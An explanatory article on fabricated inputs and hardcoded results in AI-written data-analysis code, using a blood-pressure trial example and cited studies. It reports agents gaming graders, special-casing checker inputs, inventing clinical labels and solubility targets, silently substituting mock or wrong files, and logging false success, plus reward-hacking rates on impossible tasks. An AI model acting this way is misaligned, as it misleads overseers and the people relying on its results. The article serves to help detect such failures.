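# Hardcoded constants and fabricated inputs in data analysis code written by AI models

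## What a successful run shows and what it leaves open

Language models now write and run analysis code, meaning programs that read data and compute the numbers, tables or figures of a report. Some of the resulting numbers are not based on real data. Sometimes the cause is a hardcoded constant, a value that the model typed directly into the code although the report implies it was measured or computed. Sometimes it is a fabricated input, made-up data that the report presents as real observations, either explicitly or by not saying otherwise. Either way, the program can finish without an error and print a plausible figure. The overseer (the person, organisation or second model that decides whether to trust the result) then sees the same kind of output that an honest analysis would produce.

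An agent is a language model that works in steps, writing and running code and reading files with little human input. In a typical setup, described in the documentation of OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the user's files go into a sandbox, a virtual machine where the model can run Python. The model writes a program and runs it there. If the program fails, the model can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. The last attempt is then a clean run, meaning that it ended without error and produced output in the expected form. The model then writes its answer as ordinary text, and nothing in this setup forces the figure in the text to match the one the program printed.

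Many users stop checking AI-written code once it runs without errors. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described one task they had given to an AI tool. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher judged the code by running it and seeing no errors. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with an earlier result, 2.8% mentioned a test suite, and 2.0% mentioned a colleague. These are recollections, and some respondents surely did more than they wrote down. Still, their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. People who do not program are less equipped to check the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals could not reliably find the errors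 in AI-written analyses, even with plain-language explanations of the code and repeated warnings that the AI often makes mistakes.

It is reasonable to take a successful run as evidence that code is correct, because a lot of bad code crashes. In *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark of causal analyses, seven models attempted 100 scenarios each. Of the 700 attempts, 426 ran, and 360 of those were correct. The correct attempts made up 51% of all attempts, compared with 85% of those that ran. For the strongest models, at least 93% of the attempts that ran were correct.

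A successful run is less informative when the model has already had the chance to repair its code. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about data from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, and repeated each three times. With a single attempt, 69 of the 90 programs ran and 46 answers were correct. When the model received error messages and could repair its code twice, all 90 programs ran and 69 answers were correct. The other 21 (23.3%) were wrong without any sign of it, and because every program ran, a successful run could not help identify them. A control condition that allowed the same number of attempts but withheld the error messages also produced 69 correct answers, so the messages helped a few more programs run but did not increase the number of correct answers.

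Most of those 21 answers were mistakes in unit or shape rather than fabrications. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also counts other errors alongside fabrication. It examines 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero on three benchmarks. In 405 of them, the agent had delivered a normal-looking result. The paper sorts these errors into five categories, which are "fabricated or unsupported data" and wrong selections, transformations, calculations and outputs. Rates of silent error therefore show that a clean run guarantees little, but they don't measure how often models fabricate data.

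### The equation and the three questions

The output of an analysis can be written as

y = P(x, c)

where P is the program, x the data it read and c the constants written into it. (If the program draws random numbers, the seed that starts the generator counts as part of c.) A run establishes this equation: this program, with these data and these constants, gives this output. It establishes nothing about where x and c came from. Running the program again on the same machine confirms the same equation a second time.

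Verifiable computation, a cryptographic method surveyed in *State of the Art Report* (2023), gives a much stronger guarantee than a successful run, but it doesn't establish that the input data are authentic either. One party computes something for another and attaches a proof that the output y is the agreed function f applied to the input x. *Towards a New Paradigm for Privacy and Security in Cloud Services* (2015) treats the authenticity of the data as a separate property with its own tools, such as signatures that stay valid while a program processes the signed data.

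To get from y to a finding about the world, an overseer needs answers to three questions:

1. Was x the named dataset, that is, the data that the report gives as its source?
2. Does y depend on x?
3. Is the number in the report y?

### A script with two ways to reach a result

Suppose a trial tests a blood-pressure drug on 120 patients, 60 on the drug and 60 on a placebo. The file trial.csv holds, for each patient, the arm of the trial and the fall in blood pressure. An agent writes this:

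```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
try:
    trial = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")      # 120 patients, 60 per arm
    drug = trial.loc[trial.arm == "drug", "bp_fall"]
    placebo = trial.loc[trial.arm == "placebo", "bp_fall"]
except Exception:                         # fallback branch
    drug = np.random.normal(8, 5, 60)
    placebo = np.random.normal(4, 5, 60)
diff = drug.mean() - placebo.mean()
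se = (drug.var(ddof=1) / 60 + placebo.var(ddof=1) / 60) ** 0.5
print(f"Difference: {diff:.1f} mmHg (standard error {se:.1f})")
```

When the file is in place, the script prints a difference of 4.2 mmHg. The lines under "except" are a fallback branch, code that runs only when the intended step fails. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, an error inside the "try" part makes Python skip the rest of that part, run the matching "except" part and then continue after it. So if the file has moved, or the column has a slightly different name, the script generates data for 120 made-up patients and runs to the end without showing an error message. *Agent-R²* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, uses the term "error masking" for code that catches errors and falls back to a default value. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports a real case of invented data, in which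 developers of Earth-science agents found their agents publishing made-up climate data under the names of real datasets.

How believable is the invented result? The fallback draws 60 values per arm from normal distributions with means 8 and 4 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected difference is 4. The variance of the mean of 60 such values is 5²/60, or about 0.417. The two arms are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

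√(5²/60 + 5²/60) = √0.833 ≈ 0.91 mmHg.

About 95% of fallback runs will therefore print a difference between 2.2 and 5.8. The true result of 4.2 is near the middle of that range, and about one fallback run in 23 will print exactly 4.2. If the real patients also vary by about 5 mmHg, the printed standard error will be 0.9 on both paths. In about 99% of fallback runs, the invented data will show a drug effect that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Fixing the random seed would make the output look even more convincing, because every rerun would give the same invented figure.

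Reading the script reveals the fallback branch, but not whether a particular run took it. An overseer needs some record of the run to tell, and such records are less common than code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code, while 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

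Small changes to the script show why the three questions need separate answers. If the fallback runs, the program reads no data, so x is not the named dataset. The same conclusion holds if the `try` block reads a trial.csv that the agent generated earlier, even though the file name is right and the fallback never runs.

A program can open the real dataset and still print a difference that doesn't depend on the patient data. This happens if the line "diff = 4.2" is added just before the print statement, and a log of file access would still confirm that the program opened the named file. In a less crude variant, the program reads a table of results that somebody saved earlier. For this reason, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) counts an execution as successful only if it generates fresh values.

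The script may also be correct and print 3.1 while the report lists 4.2. The agent may have copied the figure from an earlier run or from a subgroup. Such a number is misattributed, meaning a program computed it, but for a different experiment, metric or run than the one in the report.

An analysis can still be wrong when the answer to all three questions is yes. P may be the wrong program, like the Eurostat programs that returned the wrong unit. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) gives an example from tissue imaging, where judging whether an analysis suits the specimen may require comparing its results with the images. Statisticians faced the problem of choosing a suitable method long before AI agents existed. The three questions concern a more basic issue, whether the reported number came from the named data.

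### Legitimate constants and legitimate synthetic data

Almost every program contains hardcoded constants or made-up inputs, and most of them are harmless. A script that converts blood pressure from kilopascals to millimetres of mercury contains the factor 7.5. Analysts are supposed to choose settings such as a 5% significance level or a random seed. Programmers also keep test fixtures, small made-up files with known contents, to check whether their code handles them properly.

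Whether a hardcoded constant is acceptable can depend on the data. The script above divides by 60 when it computes the standard error. As long as each arm has 60 patients with complete readings, this number is part of the trial's design. If two patients drop out, the typed-in 60 is no longer the correct count, but a reader will assume that the program counted the patients.

Synthetic data, which a program generates, can be just as legitimate. The two lines in the fallback branch are nearly what a statistician would write before the trial to find out whether 60 patients per arm are enough to detect a difference of 4 mmHg. The 99% above is the result of that calculation, called the power of the trial, and it shows that 60 are enough. The lines are a disclosed simulation in a planning document, but they produce a fabricated input when they are used under the heading "Results" with the trial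 named as the source.

Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Publishing*, report a discussion in which editors of statistics and medical journals made a similar distinction. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, wanted authors who use synthetic data to disclose it, compare it with relevant real data and validate that it suits the purpose. Minge Xie, who co-edits a statistics journal, distinguished blindly substituting synthetic data for real data from established uses of simulation, such as fitting models whose likelihood can't be calculated directly. On this view, the acceptability of synthetic data depends on whether researchers report its origin, can justify its role and avoid presenting it as direct observation. The editors were exchanging opinions, not setting a common policy, but by their criterion an overseer who finds a random-number generator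 in analysis code has to read the report as well before calling it fabrication.

### Why an analysis has no test suite

Programmers have good reason to trust a successful run of a test suite, because each test compares the program's output with one already known to be right. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds programming tasks for training and evaluating models, grades solutions by the exit code of the test command, which is the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero means that all tests passed. These grades matched manual inspection of the test reports every time. The blood-pressure script also ends with exit code zero on both paths, but there zero means only that Python reached the last line.

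Analysis code is hard to test because, as with most programs, nobody has a dependable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Testers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a function that identifies leap years, which is easy to test because the right answers are known. The blood-pressure trial is needed because nobody knows the drug's true effect, so its analysis can't be tested this way. Necula could count 21 silent errors only because the Eurostat figures already existed to check the results against.

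Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that repeated attempts help an agent less in data analysis than in software. Each failed software test rules out a wrong program, so more attempts tend to bring the agent closer to a right one, whereas more attempts at a data analysis mostly produce more defensible-looking results. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no such link. Both succeeded, the first with a p-value of 0.0006 and the second with 0.855. The second agent's confidence interval was wide enough to include the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than they appear to. But someone who read only one report would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the other, even though both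 analyses used genuine data and code that ran.

Testers have partial remedies for the oracle problem. An assertion checks a condition that any correct output must meet, and differential testing compares the outputs of two programs that should agree. But in the blood-pressure script, an assertion that each arm has 60 values and that the difference lies between −20 and 20 mmHg would also pass on the fallback path.

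*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes the closest thing to a real test suite, a system that makes legitimate use of synthetic data. It generates datasets with the same column names and types as the real data. Some contain an effect of known size, others contain no effect, and some deliberately violate an assumption of the method. The analysis code has to recover the planted effect, and its diagnostics have to detect the violation. This is a serious check on P and would find, for example, a wrong formula or swapped arms in the blood-pressure script. It cannot find the missing file, because the script has a file to read during the test and the fallback branch first runs when the agent turns to the real data.

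## Hardcoded constants and answers in analysis code

A hardcoded constant can replace a whole analysis or a single step of it. The crudest kind, such as the line "diff = 4.2" right before the print statement of the blood-pressure script, is obvious to anyone who reads the code, but the programs that agents write are often harder to judge. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected many examples by running eight agent systems on 100 research tasks and keeping all the programs, logs and data files. A separate agent then checked the files from each of the 800 runs for failures. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, its findings mostly matched theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 means full agreement, 0 no more than chance).

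### A stored result

In one task, the agent had to search for the variant of a quantum error-correcting code that leaves the fewest uncorrected errors. Its program, in simplified form, did this:

```python
mask = BEST_MASK                       # answer stored in the file
if os.environ.get("QEC_RUN_SEARCH") == "1":
    mask = live_search(data)           # the search the task asked for
```

When the grader ran the program, it wrote out a stored value, so y did not depend on x. The file also contains a working search, and someone skimming it would assume that the search produced the answer. But the search runs only if the user turns on a setting outside the program, and the grader never did. The agent disclosed this in its description at the top of the program, which explained that the default path writes a precomputed answer. Fei and colleagues think a real search in an earlier session probably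 produced that answer, so it may well be right, but running the program is no evidence that it is.

### Answers keyed to the checker's inputs

A program can also compute its results properly except where someone is likely to check. Suppose an overseer tests a function on a small file whose mean is known to be 7.9:

```python
def mean_fall(path):
    if path.endswith("check_sample.csv"):    # the overseer's file
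        return 7.9
    return pd.read_csv(path)["bp_fall"].mean()
```

The function returns a hardcoded number for the file the overseer uses to check it, although it appears to average any file it receives. Its output y depends on the input x only for other files, so the test would pass even if the last line were wrong.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, calls this input special-casing. It uses the broader term "hardcoded expectations" for literals in a program that match expected values, file names, IDs or sizes in the tests. Some matches are coincidental, because zeros and empty strings are common in code. Singling out a particular input can also be correct in data analysis. For example, the household-income variable in one wave of an international survey uses 999,996 to mean "no answer", as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Coding Agents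 in Social Science*. A line that checks for exactly 999,996 and treats it as missing is correct. Without it, the analysis would treat 999,996 as the income of people who declined to answer.

### A published answer

Agents often work on problems whose answer is already written down somewhere in their files. In another of the tasks that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent had to learn the solution of a differential equation from example data. The README, a text file describing the task, happened to state the exact solution. The agent's program came down to this:

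```python
x = test["X_test"].ravel()
pred = np.sin(np.pi * x)               # formula from the README
```

The program calculates these predictions from a formula in the documentation, although they look like the output of a fitted model. It fits nothing and never opens the training data, which were the whole purpose of the task. The predictions in y do change with the test points, so an overseer who varied only those would conclude that the output depends on the data. The overseer has to check separately whether the output depends on each input.

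Fei and colleagues class the run as invalid because its score doesn't show whether the agent can learn such a solution from data. The formula was right and the error was close to zero, so the result would have satisfied an engineer who just needed the solution.

### A factor chosen to reach a target

Suppose the blood-pressure trial shows a difference of 3.1 mmHg, and an earlier publication reported 4.2. One multiplication closes the gap:

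```python
diff = 1.35 * (drug.mean() - placebo.mean())   # device calibration
```

The comment suggests that the monitors read too low and that the program corrects for it. The line would be good practice if someone had compared the monitors with a reference device and found that they understate changes by this much. But the code would look the same if the agent had worked backwards from 4.2 to get 1.35, and then the line would make the trial agree with the publication whatever the trial found.

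If the factor is typed in, the printed result still depends on the data, so a raw difference of 2.0 would print as 2.7. If the program instead computes the factor as 4.2 divided by the raw difference, the data cancel out and it prints 4.2 for any dataset (unless the raw difference is zero). If the agent applies the factor to the difference but not to the standard error of 0.9, the ratio of the two rises from 3.4 to 4.7, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

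Constants tuned to a target can look like ordinary settings. In a network intrusion detection task, an agent trained legitimate classifiers on real data and then had to choose thresholds, the scores above which the program raises an alarm. Fei and colleagues found that a script had sent candidate thresholds to the grading service, read back the accuracy on the hidden test data and kept the best ones. The log recorded 128 calls to the grader. The final program contained values such as 0.99992, which a reader could easily mistake for the result of tuning on the training data. The reported accuracy came from real data, but the thresholds contained information about the test answers.

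### Real data mixed with invented constants

When a result is computed from both real data and an invented constant, checking whether it depends on the data is not enough, because the finding may still come entirely from the constant.

Another of the agents in the same study had to learn from noisy observations how a simplified model of the atmosphere evolves. The model contains a constant F, and the observations came from a simulation with F = 8. The agent's code estimated F from the observations, but used the estimate only as a check:

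```python
F_est, se = estimate(observations)     # about 8.004
if abs(F_est - 8.0) < 5 * se:
    F = 8.0                            # the textbook value
```

The estimation is real, but any estimate within five standard errors of 8 leads to the same forecast, so only a drastic change in the observations would affect y. The forecasts had an error of exactly zero, compared with 0.21 for the best earlier method. In its notes, the agent called this ordinary model identification. Scientists often replace an estimate with a known constant, but then they can't present the constant as something they learned from the data.

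The result of a comparison can also be hardcoded. One agent claimed to compare a simpler and a more advanced calculation of how a small body spirals into a black hole. In its code, the energy loss was A in the simpler version and A + νB in the advanced one, where ν is the ratio of the masses and B is a polynomial with hand-typed coefficients. The two differ only by νB, so the reported difference reflected the agent's own polynomial. The program never loaded any results from the advanced calculation, although the report cited a paper that contains them.

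Sensitivity checks don't necessarily make up for hardcoded inputs. An agent studying why small firms fail to adopt digital technology ranked the barriers with a model whose weights it had set by hand. It disclosed that the weights were assumptions, then varied them at random by up to 40% and reported how often the top barrier stayed on top. This shows how sensitive the top ranking is to changes in the assumed weights, but it adds no information about actual firms.

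Sometimes it is possible to work out how much of a result comes from an invented value. A pooled estimate is a weighted average,

y = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where gᵢ is the effect found in study i and wᵢ its weight. With five equally weighted studies, an invented one supplies a fifth of the weight. If the four real studies average +0.1 and the invented one is −1.5, the pooled effect is −0.22. Every real study still influences the result, yet the made-up fifth has reversed its sign.

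### The meta-analysis with reconstructed means

Fei and colleagues describe a case of this kind in which an agent running MiniMax-M3 carried out a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials. The trials compared weight gain at several dose levels with that in a control group. For one source, the agent's web-reading tool returned no figures. It replied that the means, standard deviations and exact p-values were in tables stored as images, and added: "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers."

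The agent then supplied the numbers in its own code. In comments on a trial by Menten and colleagues, it wrote that it would reconstruct the mean weight gains by assuming a gain of about 2,800 g in the control group. A further comment gave the control gain reported by the trial as about 3,110 g. It filled in the means of the individual groups from such baselines and from verbal descriptions of the results. In outline, code of this kind looks as follows (the 3% is only an illustration):

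```python
control = 2800                 # assumed weight gain in grams
treated = control * 0.97       # text says "slightly lower"
```

The agent's script ran a standard meta-analysis on the reconstructed means and reported the output as findings. At a dose of 5%, the effect was +0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.94. At 15%, the effect was −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047, which the agent called "significantly negative".

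These effects are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation s. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the formulas for one trial are

g = (m₁ − m₂) / s

v = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + g² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the group means, n₁ and n₂ the group sizes and v the estimated variance of g. The usual 95% interval is g ± 1.96√v. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. This works because measured means scatter around the true mean by an amount that depends on the size of the groups, and v captures that scatter. A guessed mean doesn't behave like this. Its error is however far the guess was off, and no term in v accounts for it.

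Suppose a trial has 20 animals per group and a standard deviation of 200 g, but the only reported result is that treated animals gained slightly less. If the agent takes "slightly" to mean 3% of 2,800 g, the effect is −0.42 with an interval from −1.05 to +0.21, which is not significant. If it assumes 6%, the effect is −0.84 with an interval from −1.49 to −0.19, which is significant. The two intervals are almost equally wide because the formula treats both guesses as measurements. Pooling then gives the trial with the guessed effect the same weight as a measured trial of that size.

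The agent may have used a different formula, since its interval for the 5% dose extends further above the estimate than below it. Resampling methods can produce lopsided intervals like that, but they have the same problem, because resampling invented values doesn't measure how wrong those values are. The agent could have left out the unreadable trial, or repeated the analysis over a wide range of assumed means and reported how much the conclusion changed.

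Fei and colleagues classify the case as "result hallucination", their category for fabricated metrics, tables or charts, but place it on the border with circular validation, in which an agent tests a claim on material it made itself. They do so because some groups in the analysis used values the trials had reported, the agent openly labelled its step a reconstruction, and it had once refused to fabricate. (The refusal they quote came from the web-reading tool.) They still conclude that the main finding, on how the effect changes with the dose, rests on manufactured data. That seems right, because someone who reads only the results sees a p-value of 0.047 and not the "reconstruction" label in the script.

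### What happens when a model sees the expected answer

An agent can only steer towards a number if it knows the number. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of that knowledge. They gave models a deliberately vague task, such as removing duplicates from a list, with three example inputs, and varied only the expected outputs. In one version, the outputs kept the items in their original order, so 3, 1, 3, 2 became 3, 1, 2. In the other, the outputs were sorted, giving 1, 2, 3. The researchers then checked on new inputs whether each program the models wrote followed the rule in its examples.

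Across 120 such pairs, the five models switched rules correctly in 11.1% to 65.8% of cases. The two best models could write all the programs when the instructions stated the rule in words. They were slower to infer the rule from expected outputs, especially when it conflicted with their usual interpretation.

In the same study, models also received ordinary, clearly described problems with wrong expected outputs. On one benchmark, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.6% of problems from the description alone, 94.3% with correct example outputs and 64.3% with wrong ones. The scoring left out the example inputs, so adding a lookup table for them to an otherwise correct program would not have lowered the score. The wrong outputs must therefore have changed how the programs handled other inputs. This kind of influence would be hard to find in data analysis, because an expected answer could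 lead a model to pick a different filter or method without leaving a suspicious constant in the code. The result would still depend fully on the data. However, the models were small and wrote each program in one attempt with their reasoning mode switched off. An agent that can run its code might notice that the expected outputs contradict the description.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested stronger agents on real research by asking Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and public support for social policy. The agents always had the data, but their access to the methods, the published table of results and the original code varied. An exact match required the same significance marker, and the same odds ratio and z-score to three decimal places.

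Codex matched 1.1% of the coefficients exactly when it had the methods but no table, and 39.4% when it had the table. Claude Code averaged below 1% in both conditions. Both agents matched 100% once they had the original code. Claude Code evidently didn't copy from the table, because it reproduced less than one coefficient per run even with the whole table in its working directory.

The Codex result is harder to interpret. Two of five runs matched at least 95.8% of the odds ratios and z-scores, while two others matched almost none. (The paper elsewhere gives the number of runs per condition as ten.) Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the successful runs found the estimation routine and rounding rules of the original software. A published table makes that easier, since an agent can try different routines until its decimals match the table. Every number would then still come from the data,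 but the match would no longer independently confirm the published result.

A misprint helps to separate copying from computing. The published table marks one coefficient with two stars for significance, although its z-score of 2.458 earns only one. An agent that copied the table would have copied both stars. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, this marker failed to match in every reproduction, which suggests that even the most successful runs computed it. (Their figure of 100% for runs with the original code can't be quite exact, then.)

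In a separate experiment, the agents had to design their own test of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and some were told to select the results that best fit this hypothesis. With that instruction, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while for Codex it rose only from 3 to 5. The instruction mainly affected how Claude Code described its results, which a search for hardcoded constants would not have detected.

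### Measurements on impossible coding tasks

Developers measure test-specific hardcoding most directly with programming tasks that no correct program can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which one expected value in the test file is wrong. The study's instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to write ABORT if they could not complete the task. A model that passes the faulty test has almost certainly cheated, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expects.

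Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, covers a test using impossible coding problems. According to the summary *Reward Hacking*, the model cheated on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The summary also lists fabricated input data among the observed behaviours but gives no rate for it.

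Newer models cheat less on some tests. In November 2026, peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. However, in one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark, so an obvious test may underestimate cheating. At first, peralice also mistook several flagged runs for grading errors because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the code contained slightly different numbers from those in the descriptions, and the difference mattered. After only a couple of days' work, peralice called the findings very tentative.

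For solvable tasks, *SpecBench* (2026) compares a program's pass rate on tests the agent could see with its pass rate on hidden tests. A large gap suggests that the agent fitted its code to the visible tests, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it did not, since the hidden tests are also limited in number.

A model that rarely shows a behaviour on ordinary prompts can also still show it in unusual situations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. The model never did this on the paper's test prompts, and only a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger it. When Kane and colleagues trained just 5% of the model's adjustable weights on examples of the behaviour, the model reached 64%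 of the level that full training produced. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

It is unclear how far these rates apply to data analysis. The post *why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agentic tasks also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The post calls this weak evidence of a shared tendency, and a correlation across models doesn't give a rate for any particular kind of work.

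The coding rates probably carry over best to analyses in which the agent can see a target, such as a reproduction where it has the published table. Most analyses have no such target, so the agent has no known result to hardcode, although it can still invent a missing input. Fei and colleagues similarly found that agents fitted their work to the grader when a score was available and took other shortcuts when it wasn't, such as validating a method on data that could not prove it wrong.

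Cheating is also much harder to count in data analysis. On an impossible coding task, passing the test shows that the model cheated, but an analysis that prints the expected number may be correct. An overseer can make cheating easier to detect by deliberately putting a wrong value in the reference table that the agent sees, as the misprint did by accident. If that value reappears in the results, the agent probably took it from the table.

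## Placeholder data and synthetic substitutes for real datasets

An agent can invent data even when it doesn't know what result to expect. This often begins with the ordinary programming habit of using placeholder data, made-up values that let programmers write and test the rest of a program before a file is available. The practice is harmless if someone later replaces the values or the report discloses them. Otherwise it becomes a silent substitution, in which a made-up, smaller or different dataset replaces the named one without being disclosed.

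### From a failed download to a reported finding

Suppose the blood-pressure script has no fallback branch, and the agent first has to download trial.csv. The server responds with an error. To get on with the analysis, the agent writes a separate script:

```python
# TODO: placeholder, replace with the real trial data
print("WARNING: using mock data")
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
mock_trial = pd.DataFrame({
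    "arm": ["drug"] * 60 + ["placebo"] * 60,
    "bp_fall": np.append(rng.normal(8, 5, 60), rng.normal(4, 5, 60)),
})
mock_trial.to_csv("trial.csv", index=False)
```

The comment, the console warning and the variable name all label the data as made up, but the last line saves only two columns of values and their headings, so the saved file contains none of these labels. The new trial.csv has the right name, the right columns and 120 rows, and nothing in it shows that it isn't the real file.

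The labels still exist elsewhere, but the later steps don't use them. The comment stays in a script that nobody needs to open again. The warning appears when the agent creates the file, but not when it reruns the analysis. The analysis script loads the same values under the name "trial", so the word "mock" no longer appears.

The analysis then runs without error and prints a difference of, say, 4.2 mmHg. A second agent, or the same one many steps later, receives this output together with the task description, which mentions a trial of 120 patients. It writes that in 120 patients the drug lowered blood pressure by 4.2 mmHg more than the placebo. This is the first plainly false statement in the process, and the model that writes it may have no information that contradicts it.

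A label inside the data lasts a little longer. If the agent adds a third column with the word "mock" in every row, the label survives saving and loading, but it is lost when the script averages the bp_fall column, because the average is a single number. The average will appear in the report unlabeled unless the analysis code checks the third column and either stops or prints the label next to the result.

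*GenoMAS* (2025) describes a case in which an AI agent invented clinical data. GenoMAS is a system in which some agents prepare public datasets on gene activity and another agent tests which genes are linked to a disease. In a dataset on atherosclerosis, the preparing agent couldn't access the patients' clinical details and found only the description "pool of human cell line RNA". It then marked a random 40% of the samples as cases and gave every sample a random age between 40 and 80 and a random gender. The agent described the new column as synthetic in a code comment and wrote in its note on the dataset that it had generated the clinical data "for testing purposes only". But the system joined the invented labels to the real gene measurements and saved the table as usable for the next step.

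The table had also passed an automatic check of how the samples were split between cases and controls. Such a check can't detect invented labels, because the agent that invents them also chooses the split.

Random labels lead to a different kind of false finding than the blood-pressure script, whose invented data have a drug effect built in. Because random labels have no connection with any gene, a program that tests 20,000 genes at the 5% level will show about 1,000 as significant by chance, and the usual correction for multiple tests will remove nearly all of them. The dataset would then most likely count as evidence that no gene is linked to atherosclerosis, a conclusion as unfounded as the script's drug effect.

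The problem was rare in GenoMAS, whose developers found it in only two datasets. In both, the agent left a note that would have alerted anyone who read it, but a note in a system log is less disclosure than the journal editors quoted by Yan and colleagues wanted. *GenoMAS* recommends that a failed extraction "fail closed", meaning that the system marks the information as unavailable and leaves it out. One of its agents did this with a stroke dataset that didn't record who had had a stroke. The developers of the Earth-science agents in *From FAIR to AWARE* have since banned synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that can't reach its source must report a failure and name what is missing.

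### How technical failures lead to invented data

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) includes a timestamped log of an agent moving from real attempts to invented data. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, had six hours to improve a published model that predicts the solubility of molecules. The published model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its predictions and the true values, was 0.065.

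In the first hour, the agent ran into missing libraries and a timeout. After two hours it replaced the required model with a simpler one, which didn't finish within 30 minutes, and neither did an even smaller version. About four and a half hours in, it discovered that Python itself still worked but that loading PyTorch, the library for training neural networks, froze. Within minutes it wrote a program that drew both the molecules' features and the correct answers from a random-number generator:

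```python
y_test = np.random.normal(0.065, 0.02, n_test)
```

The program printed an error of 0.0264, which the agent described as "significantly better than the baseline of 0.065", a nominal improvement of 59%.

The line makes little sense as a simulation of the data, because 0.065 was the published model's error and not a typical solubility. It also determined the outcome in advance. The invented features contain no information about the invented answers, so the best possible strategy is to predict 0.065 every time. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, the expected error of this strategy is

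σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016.

A program that ignored its input would therefore have had about a quarter of the published error, which is also lower than the agent's 0.0264. Any standard deviation below about 0.08 would have been enough for such a program to beat the published model.

Moukpe and colleagues found synthetic data in place of the real dataset in 23 of the 45 runs they list as having gamed the task. Repeated technical failures, such as timeouts and missing libraries, occurred in 89% of the gaming runs. They don't conclude that the failures caused the behaviour, and the figure is hard to interpret without the rate in honest runs, since honest agents often have trouble with research code too.

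An agent can also substitute data without generating any. In a run described in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a user asked Magentic, an agent system running GPT-5, to analyse a file at a web address that returned error 404 ("not found"). The agent tried four versions of the address, then requested a cached copy from Google and received a web page of HTML and JavaScript. It read this page as a table with tab-separated columns, calculated summary statistics for it and saved it as parsed_data.csv. The agent logged "Successfully fetched data" and later logged that it had saved the primary dataset as data.txt, the name of the missing file. The log is wrong, and an overseer would not detect the substitution by searching the code for random-number generators.

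*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests how agents report failed downloads. It warns its LLM judge that an agent may create a fake source file and continue with the task.

### Variants of substitution

A fallback branch, which runs only when a step fails, can return a single hardcoded number instead of generating a whole dataset. Moukpe and colleagues show one that returned the published error of 0.065 when anything went wrong, so a crashed run appeared to match the published model.

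A mock file written for testing stays in use until somebody removes it. If the real trial.csv becomes available a day later, the agent has to save it over the mock file and rerun every step that used the mock data. If it saves the real file in another folder, the analysis will keep reading the mock file without warning.

An undisclosed subsample is harder to notice than synthetic data because it consists of real data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that Agent Laboratory, an automated research system, used only part of a benchmark dataset in one run and a synthetic dataset in another, and disclosed neither in the resulting papers. Testing a slow program on a subsample is sensible, but the result is less certain, and it may be biased if the rows are in a particular order.

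The blood-pressure script would hide the loss of certainty. If the agent loads only 40 patients to save time, 20 per arm, the standard error should rise to

√(5²/20 + 5²/20) ≈ 1.6 mmHg.

But the script divides by a hardcoded 60, so it will still print about 0.9. From that, a reader would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 6.0 around a difference of 4.2, when the correct interval is about 1.1 to 7.3.

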